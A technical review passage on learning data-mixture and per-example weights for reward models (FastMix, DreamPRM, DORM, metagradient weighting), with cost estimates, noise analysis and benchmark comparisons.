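*MoDoMoDo* (2025) applies the same approach, predicting results from mixture weights, to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether each answer is right. Its models also handle text and images. Like DaMo, it uses no preference pairs or learned reward model, so neither project offers much evidence about conflicting or noisy preference labels.

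### FastMix: one proxy in place of many

Tan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FastMix*, train a single proxy and adjust the weights as it learns. They draw equally from all sources and multiply each source's loss by its weight $w_i$. After a training step of size $\eta$ from parameters $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$, the target loss changes with the weight at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{target}}(\theta_{t+1})}{\partial w_i} = -\eta \, \nabla L_{\text{target}}(\theta_{t+1}) \cdot \nabla L_i(\theta_t).$$

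A source therefore gains weight when a step on its data also lowers the target loss.

In a pretraining test on the Pile, FastMix's search took 1.3 GPU hours and the final model scored 48.2. RegMix took 720.5 GPU hours with 512 proxies, and its model scored 47.2. For supervised fine-tuning, Tan and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter proxy to search for a mixture of eight sources, then trained a 7-billion-parameter math model. FastMix took 2.2 GPU hours and reached an average of 65.4. RegMix took 115.9 hours with 64 proxies. The best competing method, CLIMB, scored 59.9.

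RegMix averages 1.8 hours per proxy, so FastMix's search takes only slightly more compute than one proxy run. The comparison somewhat disadvantages RegMix, which normally uses eight times as many proxies, but Tan and colleagues lacked the resources to run more at this size.

These experiments did not apply FastMix to preference pairs, but doing so would take few changes, because FastMix needs only a differentiable loss and the Bradley–Terry loss is differentiable. Its main weakness is that it looks only one step ahead, which Tan and colleagues say makes it greedy and somewhat sensitive to noisy data. Preference labels are noisier than math solutions, so this sensitivity would matter more for reward models.

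### Why the savings shrink

RegMix can train 512 proxies because they are tiny. A model with a million parameters, trained from scratch, learns enough about text for its loss to be informative, but it would learn almost nothing about which of two answers to a coding question is better. A reward model proxy has to start from a capable language model, and Tan and colleagues report that no very small ones are available for this stage. They also warn against proxies below 0.5 billion parameters, which gave noisy and unstable weights in their industrial work, even with RegMix. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses reward models built on Qwen3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, which are realistic sizes for proxies.

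The table assumes that the compute for a run is proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data. In every search except RegMix's, the proxies train on as many pairs as the full-size model does.

| Search | Full-size model | Cost in full-size runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RegMix, 512 runs at 1M | 1B | 0.02 |
| 64 runs at 0.5B | 7B | 4.6 |
| 64 runs at 1.5B | 7B | 13.7 |
| 512 runs at 0.5B | 7B | 36.6 |
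| 64 runs at 0.5B | 70B | 0.5 |

A RegMix proxy is a thousand times smaller than the full-size model and is trained on 25 times less data, but a 0.5B reward model is only 14 times smaller than a 7B one. Cutting its data by a factor of 25 would reduce a run of 115,000 pairs to 4,600, with about 200 pairs from a source that has a 4% share. It would also hide the harm from repeating small sources. The search for a 7B reward model therefore takes more compute than training the model, though still less than 20 full-size runs like those behind Olmo 3's mixture. For a 70B model, the search still takes little compute compared with training.

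Reward models are easier to evaluate than DPO-trained models, which, as Chen and colleagues point out, have to generate answers for another model to grade. A reward model only has to score existing responses. Scoring a pair takes roughly a third of the compute of training on it, so testing on 2,000 pairs adds about 0.6% to the compute of a training run on 115,000 pairs.

There may be a much cheaper shortcut. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) trains one model per source and averages their predictions to imitate a model trained on the mixture. For a reward model, the estimated target loss would be

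$$\hat L(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{z} \log \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, p_i(z)$$

where $p_i(z)$ is the probability that specialist $i$ gives to the preferred response in pair $z$, and $n$ is the number of target pairs. The specialists together make one pass over the pool, which at 0.5B costs 7% of a 7B run. After that, trying a new mixture costs almost nothing. In the toy case with long and short answers, this estimate is exact. But a real mixed model can tell from the prompt which source to follow, which a fixed average cannot imitate. The method seems better for ruling out poor mixtures than for picking the best one.

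### How noise can hide the best mixture

With 500 target pairs and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018,$$

or 1.8 percentage points. Comparing two models on the same pairs reduces the noise, because only the pairs where exactly one model is right count. If these make up 10% of the set, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points. Detecting a one-point difference at two standard errors would take 4,000 pairs.

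The real differences may well be this small. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide a budget between example answers and preference pairs. For most tasks, between 55% and 75% of the range of ratios came within 10% of the best score. They studied a different ratio, and 10% is a generous tolerance, but Anthropic's large reward models had a similar plateau.

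Picking the best run exaggerates its score, as with Olmo 3's nine candidates. Among 64 equally good mixtures, the winner would look about 2.3 points better than the average if the 1.4-point noise in each comparison is independent across runs. A fitted function helps by pooling evidence from all the runs, which averages out differences in random seeds and data order. Neither the fit nor more proxy runs can correct for an unrepresentative set of 500 target pairs, since every run is graded on the same pairs.

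### Loss as the regression target

Held-out loss should usually be easier to predict than accuracy, because accuracy changes only when a pair's two scores swap order, while the loss changes whenever the difference between them does. Tan and colleagues had this problem with benchmark accuracy, which often barely moved until they changed the weights substantially.

A simple example shows roughly how much better loss is than accuracy at detecting an improvement. Suppose a reward model is well calibrated, is right on 80% of pairs and has normally distributed score differences. A second model, trained on a better mixture, scores every preferred response slightly higher, with enough random variation that exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of pairs. Relative to the noise, the improvement is then nearly twice as large in loss as in accuracy, so accuracy would need more than three times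 as many pairs to show it as clearly.

But loss also penalizes overconfidence, which may not matter for the intended use. In this model, doubling every score leaves the accuracy unchanged but raises the average loss from 0.43 to 0.51. A mixture that repeats a small source many times could look bad only because it makes a model overconfident in this way. A developer who only needs to rank answers can fix this by dividing each proxy's scores by a constant, fitted on separate pairs, before computing the loss.

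Mislabeled target pairs also distort the loss, because the loss on such a pair grows as the model becomes more confident in the right answer. In a set of 500 pairs, one wrong label adds 0.012 to the average loss if the model scores the better response 6 points higher.

The loss can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. On the Orca fine-tuning collection, Li and colleagues found that validation loss did not track benchmark scores, and all the weightings they tried did about equally well on the benchmarks. They attribute the mismatch to validation data that looked little like the benchmarks. A reward model's target set should therefore resemble the responses it will judge.

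### A feasible design

For ten sources and a 7B reward model, a reasonable search might use 64 runs on a 0.5B or 0.6B model from the same family. About 50 runs would each use a different mixture, with every source at 2% or more, to fit the function that predicts performance from the mixture weights. Eight would test its predictions on mixtures left out of the fit, and the remaining six would repeat one mixture with different seeds to measure the noise. If the predictions on the eight test mixtures are no better than chance, the search should stop.

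Every proxy should train on as many pairs as the full-size model, so that a given weight produces the same number of repetitions at both sizes. The target set should have several thousand carefully checked pairs, divided into parts by the kinds of judgment that matter. Shukor and colleagues' law at a single scale has 21 numbers to fit for each part, and 50 mixtures are enough to fit them, though with little margin. Fifty runs are less adequate for LightGBM, which by default requires at least 20 examples in each leaf, so each tree could have only two leaves.

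*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that its formulas had lower errors than earlier laws on 64 pretraining runs, with fewer free parameters. They could also be worth trying.

In the final step, the optimizer should cap how often the mixture repeats any source. Tan and colleagues suggest at most three passes, which they found more reliable than penalizing uneven weights. Averaging the best candidates, as RegMix does, guards against picking a mixture whose loss the function happens to underestimate.

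The developer should then train four full-size models: two with the best predicted mixtures, one with equal shares and one with weights set by hand. The Thomson result makes the hand-weighted model particularly important. The proxies use as much compute as 4.6 full-size runs, so the whole project uses about as much as 8.6 runs at 7B. Gradient-based methods, which Driss and colleagues apply to reward models, avoid most of these separate runs.

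## Learning source weights by bilevel optimization

FastMix adjusts the source weights during a single training run to lower the loss on a target set. *DreamPRM* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar form of bilevel optimization to learn one weight for each of 15 datasets while training a reward model.

### Scores for reasoning steps

The reward models discussed so far score a whole response. DreamPRM trains a process reward model, which scores a solution after every reasoning step. Each score estimates the probability that the solution so far will lead to the right answer. The training data are questions with known answers about images such as charts and geometry diagrams. They contain no preference pairs, but the weighting method, like FastMix, would also work with the Bradley–Terry loss.

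Paying people to label every step is expensive, so Cao and colleagues used Monte Carlo labels. They cut a solution off after step $i$, had a language model finish it several times, and counted how often it reached the known answer:

$$p_i = \frac{\text{correct completions}}{\text{all completions}}$$

If six of eight completions are correct, the label is 0.75. Such labels are noisy: with eight completions and a true chance of 50%, the standard error is about 18 percentage points. The labels can also be too high, since a model that guesses among four options after a bad step is still right a quarter of the time. These problems are probably worse in some sources than in others, which is one reason to weight the sources differently.

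### The inner and outer problems

Let $V_\theta(x, y_{\le i})$ be the reward model's score for the first $i$ steps of solution $y$ to question $x$. The inner problem trains the model on the weighted sum of squared errors over the sources:

$$\theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{k=1}^{15} w_k L_k(\theta), \qquad L_k(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y) \in D_k} \sum_i \big(V_\theta(x, y_{\le i}) - p_i\big)^2$$

The outer problem uses a target set of about 1,000 questions from MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images in 30 subjects. Its loss imitates how people use the finished model, which is to pick the best of several complete solutions. That requires a single score per solution, so Cao and colleagues add up the log-odds of the step scores $v_i$. They then compare the total with $c$, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise:

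$$J = \sum_{\text{target set}} \Big(\sigma\Big(\sum_i \log \frac{v_i}{1-v_i}\Big) - c\Big)^2$$

Because the log-odds are summed, five steps that each score 0.7 give a combined score of 0.986. The outer loss may therefore favor weights that correct this overconfidence as well as weights that improve the ranking of solutions.

### Unrolling a few steps

To compute the exact gradient of $J$ with respect to the weights, one would have to know how the fully trained model changes with each weight. Unrolling replaces the full training run with a few steps. With a single step, the gradient for source $k$ is the dot product that FastMix uses. Over $S$ steps of plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$, from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_S$, it becomes

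$$\frac{\partial J(\theta_S)}{\partial w_k} = -\eta \sum_{s=0}^{S-1} \nabla J(\theta_S)^\top \big[(I - \eta H_{S-1}) \cdots (I - \eta H_{s+1})\big] \nabla L_k(\theta_s)$$

where $H_r$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss at step $r$. The product in brackets accounts for the way an early change in the parameters alters later steps. With a small learning rate, it is close to the identity matrix $I$, and the gradient is nearly a sum of $S$ dot products.

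DreamPRM alternates between five training steps on the reward model and one update of the source weights. The run has 10,000 iterations and takes about ten hours on two A100 GPUs. All source weights start at 1 and don't have to sum to one.

A horizon of five steps misses slow effects, such as overfitting to a small source after several passes over it. The algorithm keeps updating the weights, so it can react once the overfitting begins. But the best weight for a source then depends on the stage of training, so the weights at the end of the run may not be the best fixed weights for a new run. Longer unrolling reduces this problem, and metagradient methods follow much longer stretches of training.

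### Results on five benchmarks

DreamPRM's reward model is based on Qwen2-VL and has 2 billion parameters. After sampling, each of the 15 sources had about 1,000 examples. For each test question, an 8-billion-parameter model, InternVL-2.5-8B-MPO, wrote eight candidate solutions, and the reward model picked one. Cao and colleagues compared DreamPRM with a reward model trained without source weights and with two rules for selecting data. The s1 rule selects for quality, difficulty and diversity, while CaR groups the questions into clusters and ranks them. The table shows accuracy in percent and the mean of the five columns.

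| Method | WeMath | MathVista | MathVision | MMVet | MMStar | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One solution, no selection | 51.7 | 65.4 | 20.4 | 55.9 | 58.9 | 50.5 |
| Majority vote | 56.4 | 67.1 | 20.7 | 57.4 | 59.6 | 52.2 |
| Unweighted reward model | 54.2 | 67.2 | 20.6 | 58.9 | 60.8 | 52.3 |
| s1 selection | 57.1 | 65.8 | 20.2 | 60.1 | 60.4 | 52.7 |
| CaR selection | 54.7 | 67.5 | 21.0 | 60.6 | 61.1 | 53.0 |
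| DreamPRM | 57.4 | 68.9 | 22.1 | 61.4 | 62.3 | 54.4 |

DreamPRM beats the unweighted reward model by 1.5 to 3.2 points, or 2.1 on average. The paper's text gives the gain as 2% to 3%, which is slightly too high for three of the five benchmarks. The unweighted model is hardly better than a majority vote among the eight solutions, which requires no training.

One ablation gives a rough idea of the noise. It removes bilevel optimization, which should leave something close to the unweighted model. Its scores differ from that model's by up to 2.3 points on a single benchmark, but by only 0.3 on average. The average gain is therefore probably real, but the gains on individual benchmarks are less certain.

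Another ablation drops the special outer loss but still learns the weights. The mean falls to 52.4, about the same as with no weights. In this experiment, learning weights helped only when the outer loss matched how the reward model would be used.

### What the weights track

The learned weights range from 0.55 for AI2D, a set of school science diagrams, to 1.49 for M3CoT, which has multi-step questions from several subjects. If the 15 weights average about 1, M3CoT has roughly 10% of the total weight and AI2D roughly 4%, versus 6.7% each under equal weighting. These changes are modest compared with DoReMi's on the Pile.

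Cao and colleagues interpret the weights as a measure of data quality. Many AI2D questions are easy, and people can answer some of them without looking at the image, whereas M3CoT questions tend to require both the image and several steps of reasoning. But difficulty alone doesn't explain very well why FigureQA, which consists of yes/no questions about computer-generated charts, also received a weight of about 1.5. A weight measures how much a source helps this 2B model judge solutions to MMMU questions. That depends on both the source's quality and its resemblance to MMMU, which contains many charts and diagrams.

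### Stronger generators and larger reward models

Cao and colleagues also had the finished reward model choose among eight solutions from stronger models. On MathVista, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 74.4% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 80.6% to 85.2% for o4-mini. This is useful to anyone who wants a small model to check a larger one's work. There was no unweighted reward model for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the weights.

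The paper reports no test of whether the learned weights also suit a larger reward model. One could test this by training a 7B reward model once with the learned weights and once with equal weights, then comparing the two. The paper's evidence of transfer concerns whose solutions the reward model can judge, and all of it comes from the same 2B model.

### From source weights to example weights

In *DreamPRM-1.5*, Cao and Xie (2025) replaced the source weights with a weight for each example. They argue that one number per dataset is too coarse, because even AI2D has some hard questions that require the image. Even when they tuned the source weights on the test data, the score remained below that of a perfect judge, which would pick a right answer whenever at least one of the eight candidates was right.

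The method has two versions. The table version stores a separate weight for every training example. The network version uses a neural network with 41 parameters to compute the weights from the reward model's internal representation.

The simplest form of example weighting often diverged or oscillated. Cao and Xie trace this to weights and model parameters learning at different speeds. Over 50,000 steps that each draw one example, each weight gets about 50 updates in a table of 1,000, about five in a table of 10,000, and usually one or none in a table of 100,000. With 1,000 examples, the weights settled before the reward model had adapted, and the losses kept oscillating. With 100,000, the weights barely moved from their starting values. The table worked best with 10,000 examples and the network with 100,000, presumably because all examples share the network's parameters.

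Two further changes made training more stable. Cao and Xie kept all weights between 0 and 2, and they first fine-tuned the reward model on 20,000 examples so that it could already judge steps when the weights began to change.

The final reward model has 1 billion parameters and picks among eight answers from GPT-5-mini. Its target set comes from MMMU-Pro, a harder variant of MMMU. The table shows accuracy on the MMMU validation set.

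| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini alone | 80.0 |
| Majority vote | 81.4 |
| Reward model without weights | 79.1 |
| DreamPRM | 81.2 |
| Example weights, network | 83.6 |
| Example weights, table | 84.6 |

Other comparisons are less favorable to example weights. In a preliminary experiment with 100,000 training examples for every method, source weights scored 80.9, the table 81.2 and the network 83.6. The test set was 450 questions, half of MMMU's validation set, so each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points.

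Both papers also test on four benchmarks for which the same InternVL model wrote eight solutions per question. Across these four, the original DreamPRM averaged 52.7, the network 52.5 and the table 52.4. The newer reward model is half the size and was trained on different data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting method. Still, example weights show a clear advantage only on MMMU, the benchmark that most resembles the target set.

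### Several criteria at once

DreamPRM has one target loss, so in principle there is one best mixture. But developers often care about several criteria that conflict. In the toy case with long and short answers, more weight on source 1 lowers the loss on source 1 and raises it on source 2, so no mixture is best for both. A mixture is called Pareto optimal if no other mixture lowers the loss on one source without raising it on the other. In the toy case, every weight from 0 to 1 is Pareto optimal, and the resulting pairs of losses form the Pareto front.

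Zhang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Problems*, developed an algorithm for finding points on this front. A developer first chooses a positive importance $\lambda_s$ for each criterion $s$. The algorithm then looks for weights that minimize the largest weighted loss:

$$\min_{w} \max_s \; \lambda_s J_s(\theta^*(w))$$

Different values of $\lambda$ give different points on the front. Minimizing a weighted sum of the losses is simpler, but it can miss parts of the front that curve inward. The algorithm avoids nested training runs by replacing the inner problem with the constraint that the gradient of the training loss is zero, and penalizing violations. Zhang and colleagues prove that it converges if the training loss is convex in the model's parameters. The loss is not convex for neural networks with several layers, so the theorem does not cover their own reward model experiment.

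That experiment used HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each criterion had its own validation set. The reward model was a small network of fully connected layers rather than a language model. Its input was text that a pretrained encoder had turned into 500 numbers. The three training sources contained the same prompts and responses, but one had the coherence scores, another had the verbosity scores, and the third had random scores.

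With a squared loss and identical inputs, the ideal model predicts the weighted average of the three scores. For example, if a response scores 4 for coherence and 2 for verbosity, weights of 0.75 and 0.25, with zero on the third score, give a prediction of 3.5. The weights therefore determine what the reward model should measure. A larger model could not resolve the conflict, because the contradictory scores belong to the same prompt and response.

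To explore the front, Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.96 for each of the five criteria in turn and to 0.01 for the other four. In a plot of inverse losses, their method's results covered an area 36% to 67% larger than the results of three earlier algorithms did. The search converged in about 70 seconds, compared with more than 500 seconds for the fastest alternative. Complexity and verbosity behaved alike and differed from the other three criteria, which makes sense because both are closely related to length.

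The paper reports the losses but not the learned weights, so readers cannot check whether the random scores ended up with a weight near zero. A separate experiment fine-tuned language models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on good and bad HelpSteer responses. The algorithm ran separately at each size, so the experiment shows that it can handle larger models but does not test whether weights transfer between sizes.

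### DORM: quality estimates as a starting point

*DORM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied bilevel optimization to reward models for ordinary chat responses. It used five sources: HelpSteer2, OpenAssistant2, Magpie (synthetic data), OffsetBias (pairs meant to counter common biases of automated judges) and WildGuard (safety data). The reward model, based on Mistral NeMo 12B, is trained with a squared loss to predict ratings for 12 attributes, and a weighted sum of the ratings gives one score.

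DORM starts with an estimate of how useful each example is. The researchers run a reward model several times on the same example while randomly switching off some of its neurons. The variance of the predictions, $u_i$, measures the model's uncertainty. The disagreement, $q_i$, is the distance between the average prediction and the label, divided by the range of the predictions. The initial weight is

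$$w_i^0 = \exp(u_i - \gamma q_i)$$

where $\gamma$ sets the penalty for disagreement. The idea is that an uncertain model can still learn something from an example, whereas a confident model that disagrees with the label may have found an error. In a small check on HelpSteer2, 1,000 examples with close human ratings had an average uncertainty of 0.23 and disagreement of 0.34. For 1,000 examples with artificial noise in their ratings, the figures were 0.14 and 0.62. With $\gamma = 1$, the formula gives these averages weights of 0.90 and 0.62. The difference goes in the right direction, but it is not large.

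Bilevel optimization then refines the weights, with a penalty $\beta(w_i - w_i^0)^2$ on deviations from their initial values. The method is formulated to weight individual examples, but Zhang and colleagues assigned one weight per source to save compute, leaving only five weights to learn.

They also avoid second derivatives, which take a lot of compute and memory in large models. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ScaleBiO*, had already used a similar method to weight fine-tuning data for language models with up to 32 billion parameters. It trains two copies of the model. One copy, $u$, learns only from the weighted training data, while the other, $\theta$, also learns from the target set. In DORM, the weight of source $k$ then changes according to

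$$w_k \leftarrow w_k - \eta\Big[2\beta(w_k - w_k^0) + \alpha\big(L_k(\theta) - L_k(u)\big)\Big]$$

where $\alpha$, set to 10, is the importance of the training loss relative to the target loss. If learning from the target set makes $\theta$ worse than $u$ on a source, the source conflicts with the target and loses weight. If it makes $\theta$ better, the source gains weight.

With 50,000 training samples and 5,000 target samples, the 12B model scored 90.5% on RewardBench. ArmoRM, an 8B model trained on about 585,000 samples, scored 90.4%. The saving in data is less striking compared with URM, another 8B model, which the paper lists at 89.9% with 20,000 samples. Zhang and colleagues also mention two 8B models that scored 93.1%, made possible by the release of a carefully filtered dataset.

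The ablations used a smaller target set of 3,500 samples. Models without bilevel optimization received those samples as extra training data.

| Method | RewardBench average |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 85.3 |
| Initial weights only | 86.4 |
| Bilevel optimization only | 89.1 |
| Both | 90.2 |

Bilevel optimization adds 3.8 points and the initial weights add 1.1, each with or without the other. But bilevel optimization also changes how the model uses the target samples, because $\theta$ trains on them directly. If the source weights sum to one, the target samples get one eleventh (9%) of the total weight, while pooling all the data gives them 6.5%. This small difference is unlikely to explain the gain. With 10,000 target samples, their share is 9% under bilevel optimization and 17% under pooling, yet DORM still beat ordinary training by 5.9 points. A run with fixed equal weights and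 the same use of the target set would show how much the learned weights contribute.

During training, the average weight of HelpSteer2 rose from 0.26 to 0.32 and that of Magpie from 0.22 to 0.31. WildGuard stayed near 0.24, while OpenAssistant2 fell from 0.13 to 0.07 and OffsetBias from 0.16 to 0.06. Zhang and colleagues take the low weights as a sign of noisy or unreliable data. But the target set seems to contain equal numbers of held-out samples from all five sources, so the low weight of OffsetBias could also mean that what a model learns from it helps little on the other four.

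### How much depends on the target set

All these methods assume that the target set represents what the developer wants. With 50,000 training samples, DORM's RewardBench average rose from 90.2% with 3,500 target samples to 90.5% with 5,000 and 91.5% with 10,000. This suggests that small target sets limit the search, although some of the gain could come from training on the additional samples.

Zhang and colleagues also tested DORM with label noise, using a 3B reward model. DORM's lead over ordinary training grew from 2.7 points with no added noise to 3.6 points when 10,000 of the 50,000 labels were flipped. They acknowledge that a poor target set could mislead the method, but the experiment doesn't show by how much because the 10,000 target samples stayed clean.

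DreamPRM-1.5 contains the most direct test. Cao and Xie split the MMMU validation set in half and tested on one half. They learned the weights once with the other half as the target set and once with the test half itself. The reward model never trained on the test questions, but in the second case the weights were learned from them. The table shows accuracy on the test half.

| Kind of weights | Training examples | Target: other half | Target: test half | Gap |
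| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | 100,000 | 80.9 | 84.8 | 3.9 |
| Example, table | 1,000 | 82.4 | 88.7 | 6.3 |
| Example, table | 10,000 | 83.8 | 88.7 | 4.9 |
| Example, table | 100,000 | 81.2 | 82.5 | 1.3 |
| Example, network | 1,000 | 80.9 | 89.1 | 8.2 |
| Example, network | 10,000 | 82.0 | 87.1 | 5.1 |
| Example, network | 100,000 | 83.6 | 85.0 | 1.4 |

If the split was random, the gaps more likely come from fitting the particular questions in the target set than from differences between the target and test distributions, which Cao and Xie consider the main cause of such gaps. Two random halves of one benchmark have the same distribution. Even 20 source weights produced a gap of 3.9 points, about as large as the gains these papers report. Something other than the weights may have contributed to the 8.2-point gap for the network with 1,000 examples, since its weights barely moved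 in the ordinary run.

Tests on other benchmarks are more encouraging. DreamPRM learned its weights on MMMU and beat the unweighted model on five other benchmarks. DreamPRM-1.5 learned its weights on MMMU-Pro and raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy on R-Bench-V, another visual reasoning benchmark, from 27.9% to 31.3% with four candidates per question, though this comparison again lacks an unweighted reward model as a baseline.

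None of these experiments replaces the target set with a different kind of data, or adds errors to its labels, while keeping everything else the same. A simpler check would be to learn the weights separately on each half of the target set. If AI2D got a weight of 0.55 from one half and 1.2 from the other, its weight would mostly reflect which questions happened to be in the target set.

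## Example weights learned on a 0.5B reward model and reused up to 7B

DreamPRM and DORM learned their weights on the same model they then evaluated. In an October 2026 paper, Driss and colleagues learned weights for individual preference pairs on a 0.5B reward model and reused them unchanged on models of up to 7B. This seems to be the most direct published test of whether weights from a small reward model help a larger one. Four of the seven authors are at Arena, which runs the website that supplied most of the data. The other three are at Hiddenweights, a company with a commercial interest in the result because it wants to automate data mixing and reward modeling for its customers.

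### Metagradient descent

Let $v_z$ be the weight of preference pair $z$, and let $J$ be the loss on the target set after training. The metagradient $\partial J/\partial v_z$ tells how the final target loss would change if pair $z$ counted slightly more during training. Metagradient descent starts with every weight at 1, trains a model, computes the metagradient and moves the weights against it:

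$$v \leftarrow \big[\,v - \eta\, \nabla_v J(\theta(v))\,\big]_+$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size, and the brackets replace negative weights with zero. The procedure then repeats with the new weights.

DreamPRM's formula for a few unrolled steps also holds for hundreds, but the computation runs backward through training and needs the model's state at every step. Storing hundreds of copies of a large model is impractical. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) solves this with REPLAY, an algorithm that saves some of the states and recomputes the rest.

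The training run must also respond smoothly to the weights, so that doubling a small change in a weight roughly doubles its effect. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) reports that many standard training setups fail this condition, but that developers can often adjust them to meet it. The paper used metagradients to predict the losses after removing random 1% subsets of the data used to fine-tune Gemma 2B. These predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the losses after retraining, while earlier methods did no better than chance. The predictions apply to one particular run, with its own initial parameters and data order.

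Metagradients are harder to use over very long training runs. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. On a model with 86 million parameters, the metagradient through all 30,518 steps overflowed. Clipping it gave finite values, but their rank correlation with retraining results was only about 0.2. Over windows of 100 steps on a 152-million-parameter model, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99.

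### Ten segments per pass

Driss and colleagues divide each pass over the data into segments, usually ten. They train on one segment, compute the metagradient through that segment alone, and update the weights before moving to the next. After the last segment, they reset the model to its initial parameters but keep the weights. One pass over 155,577 pairs in batches of 128 takes about 1,215 steps, so each of ten segments has about 122 steps. That is close to the window length that worked for Lee and colleagues, although fine-tuning a pretrained model is a different setting.

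Using segments reduces the compute needed for the search because the weights are updated ten times per pass instead of once. However, each pair appears in only one segment, so its weight changes only once per pass. In some of the experiments, every update raises or lowers a weight by 0.1. Over ten passes, a pair's weight can therefore go from 1 to at most 2, or down to 0, which removes the pair.

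Very short segments did much worse. This seems to conflict with *DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), which learned weights for pretraining text and got very similar results from two steps and from longer windows of up to eight. Both findings can hold if the benefit appears only over longer stretches. On a pool of 30,000 pairs, Driss and colleagues compared single steps with a full pass of 234 steps.

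### A weighting rule with 4,609 parameters

A separate weight for every pair has an obvious drawback, which is that new pairs have no weight. Driss and colleagues therefore also learned a rule that computes a weight from the text:

$$v_z = \log\big(1 + e^{a^\top \phi(z) + b}\big)$$

The vector $\phi(z)$ joins the embeddings of the prompt and the two responses. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's content. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small produces 1,536 numbers for each text, so $a$ has 4,608 coefficients, and the constant $b$ brings the total to 4,609. The outer function keeps every weight positive. When $a^\top\phi(z)+b$ is −2, 0 or 2, the weight is 0.13, 0.69 or 2.13.

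The metagradient for the rule follows from the chain rule:

$$\nabla_a J = \sum_z \frac{\partial J}{\partial v_z}\; \sigma\big(a^\top \phi(z) + b\big)\, \phi(z)$$

Every pair in a segment contributes to the same coefficients, so if coding pairs tend to lower the target loss, the rule raises the weights of all similar pairs, including unseen ones. But the rule adds up separate contributions from the three texts, so it can favor coding prompts or a certain style of answer, but its weights cannot reflect whether an answer fits its prompt.

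DataRater uses a more flexible rule, a transformer with 50 million parameters that scores the text itself. During the search, DataRater turns these scores into weights that sum to one within each batch. Afterward, Calian and colleagues use the scores to drop the least useful text instead of reweighting it. The share worth dropping was 10% for C4, a carefully filtered web collection, and 75% for the Pile.

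The small linear rule has about a tenth as many parameters as individual weights, but it reached about the same test loss, averaged over three random seeds, on 45,000 human pairs plus up to 2,000 pairs from science, math and coding. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from the kind of text in a pair, and less from the quirks of single pairs.

### The data

Most of the pairs come from Arena, where users compare answers from two language models. Driss and colleagues combined two public releases and kept the conversations with a single exchange and a clear winner. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes one of the releases, which contains 140,000 conversations.

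| Dataset | Pairs | Labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 155,577 | Votes by Arena's users |
| Bot | 10,000 | Votes that Arena flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users |
| Gemini | 155,577 | Gemini 3 Flash's choices on the same pairs as Human |
| Expert | 3,000 target, 547 test | Arena votes on sophisticated, specialized prompts |
| STEM | 6,796 target, 6,796 test | Qualified annotators, or checks of mathematical correctness |

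Gemini's labels match the human votes on 68% of pairs. Some of the disagreements aren't Gemini's mistakes, since people also disagree with one another. Expert resembles the training data, because about 5.5% of Arena's preference data counts as expert. STEM draws on two other preference datasets and differs much more from the training data.

Unless stated otherwise, the reward model starts from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and is trained for one epoch with the Bradley–Terry loss. A further 100 pairs, outside the target and test sets, are used to choose which checkpoint to keep.

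### Training on Arena votes for STEM judgments

An unweighted model trained on the human pairs had a loss of 0.6631 on the STEM test set, not far below the 0.693 of a model that scores every response equally. Learned weights lowered the loss from 0.6631 to 0.5572, a reduction of 16%. The test loss fell with almost every pass the search made over the data.

A second experiment compared learned weights with three older data selection methods, which estimate how much each pair helps on the target and keep only the highest-scoring pairs for training. Learned weights reached a loss of 0.578. The best selection method, TRAK, reached 0.619 by dropping the lowest-scoring 10% of pairs.

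| Selection method | Loss keeping 10% | Loss keeping 90% | Kept pairs preferring the shorter response, at 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TracIn | 1.739 | 0.643 | 80.6% |
| Influence functions | 1.764 | 0.627 | 57.2% |
| TRAK | 1.023 | 0.619 | 45.3% |

In the full dataset, annotators preferred the shorter response in 40.3% of pairs. Selecting only a tenth of the data with TracIn doubled that share, which may have taught the model to reward brevity. Repetition probably contributed too, because Driss and colleagues kept the number of training steps constant, so a model given a tenth of the pairs trained on each one ten times.

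The paper does not explain why the same method reaches a loss of 0.5572 in one experiment and 0.578 in the other. The baselines also seem to differ, since Driss and colleagues describe 0.578 as a 15% reduction, which implies an unweighted loss of about 0.68 instead of 0.6631. The experiments probably used different training settings or different ways of choosing the checkpoint. It is safer to compare 0.5572 only with 0.6631, and 0.578 only with 0.619 and the implied 0.68. By the second comparison, dropping 10% of the pairs with TRAK achieves about 60% of the improvement that learned weights do.

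Learned weights also beat the best selection method on three other pools of training data, by 0.025 to 0.033, but they need more compute. On 77,000 human pairs, four passes took 58.3 GPU hours and reached a loss of 0.635. With fewer passes, one of the selection methods did better with the same compute or less.

### How much of the gain could be calibration

The paper reports these STEM results only as losses, so they don't show how much accuracy improved, if at all. Losses of 0.6631 and 0.5572 would correspond to accuracies of about 62% and 75% if each reward model were perfectly calibrated and equally confident on every pair. But two models that both rank about 75% of pairs correctly could also have these losses, if the first model's score differences were twice as large as the second's.

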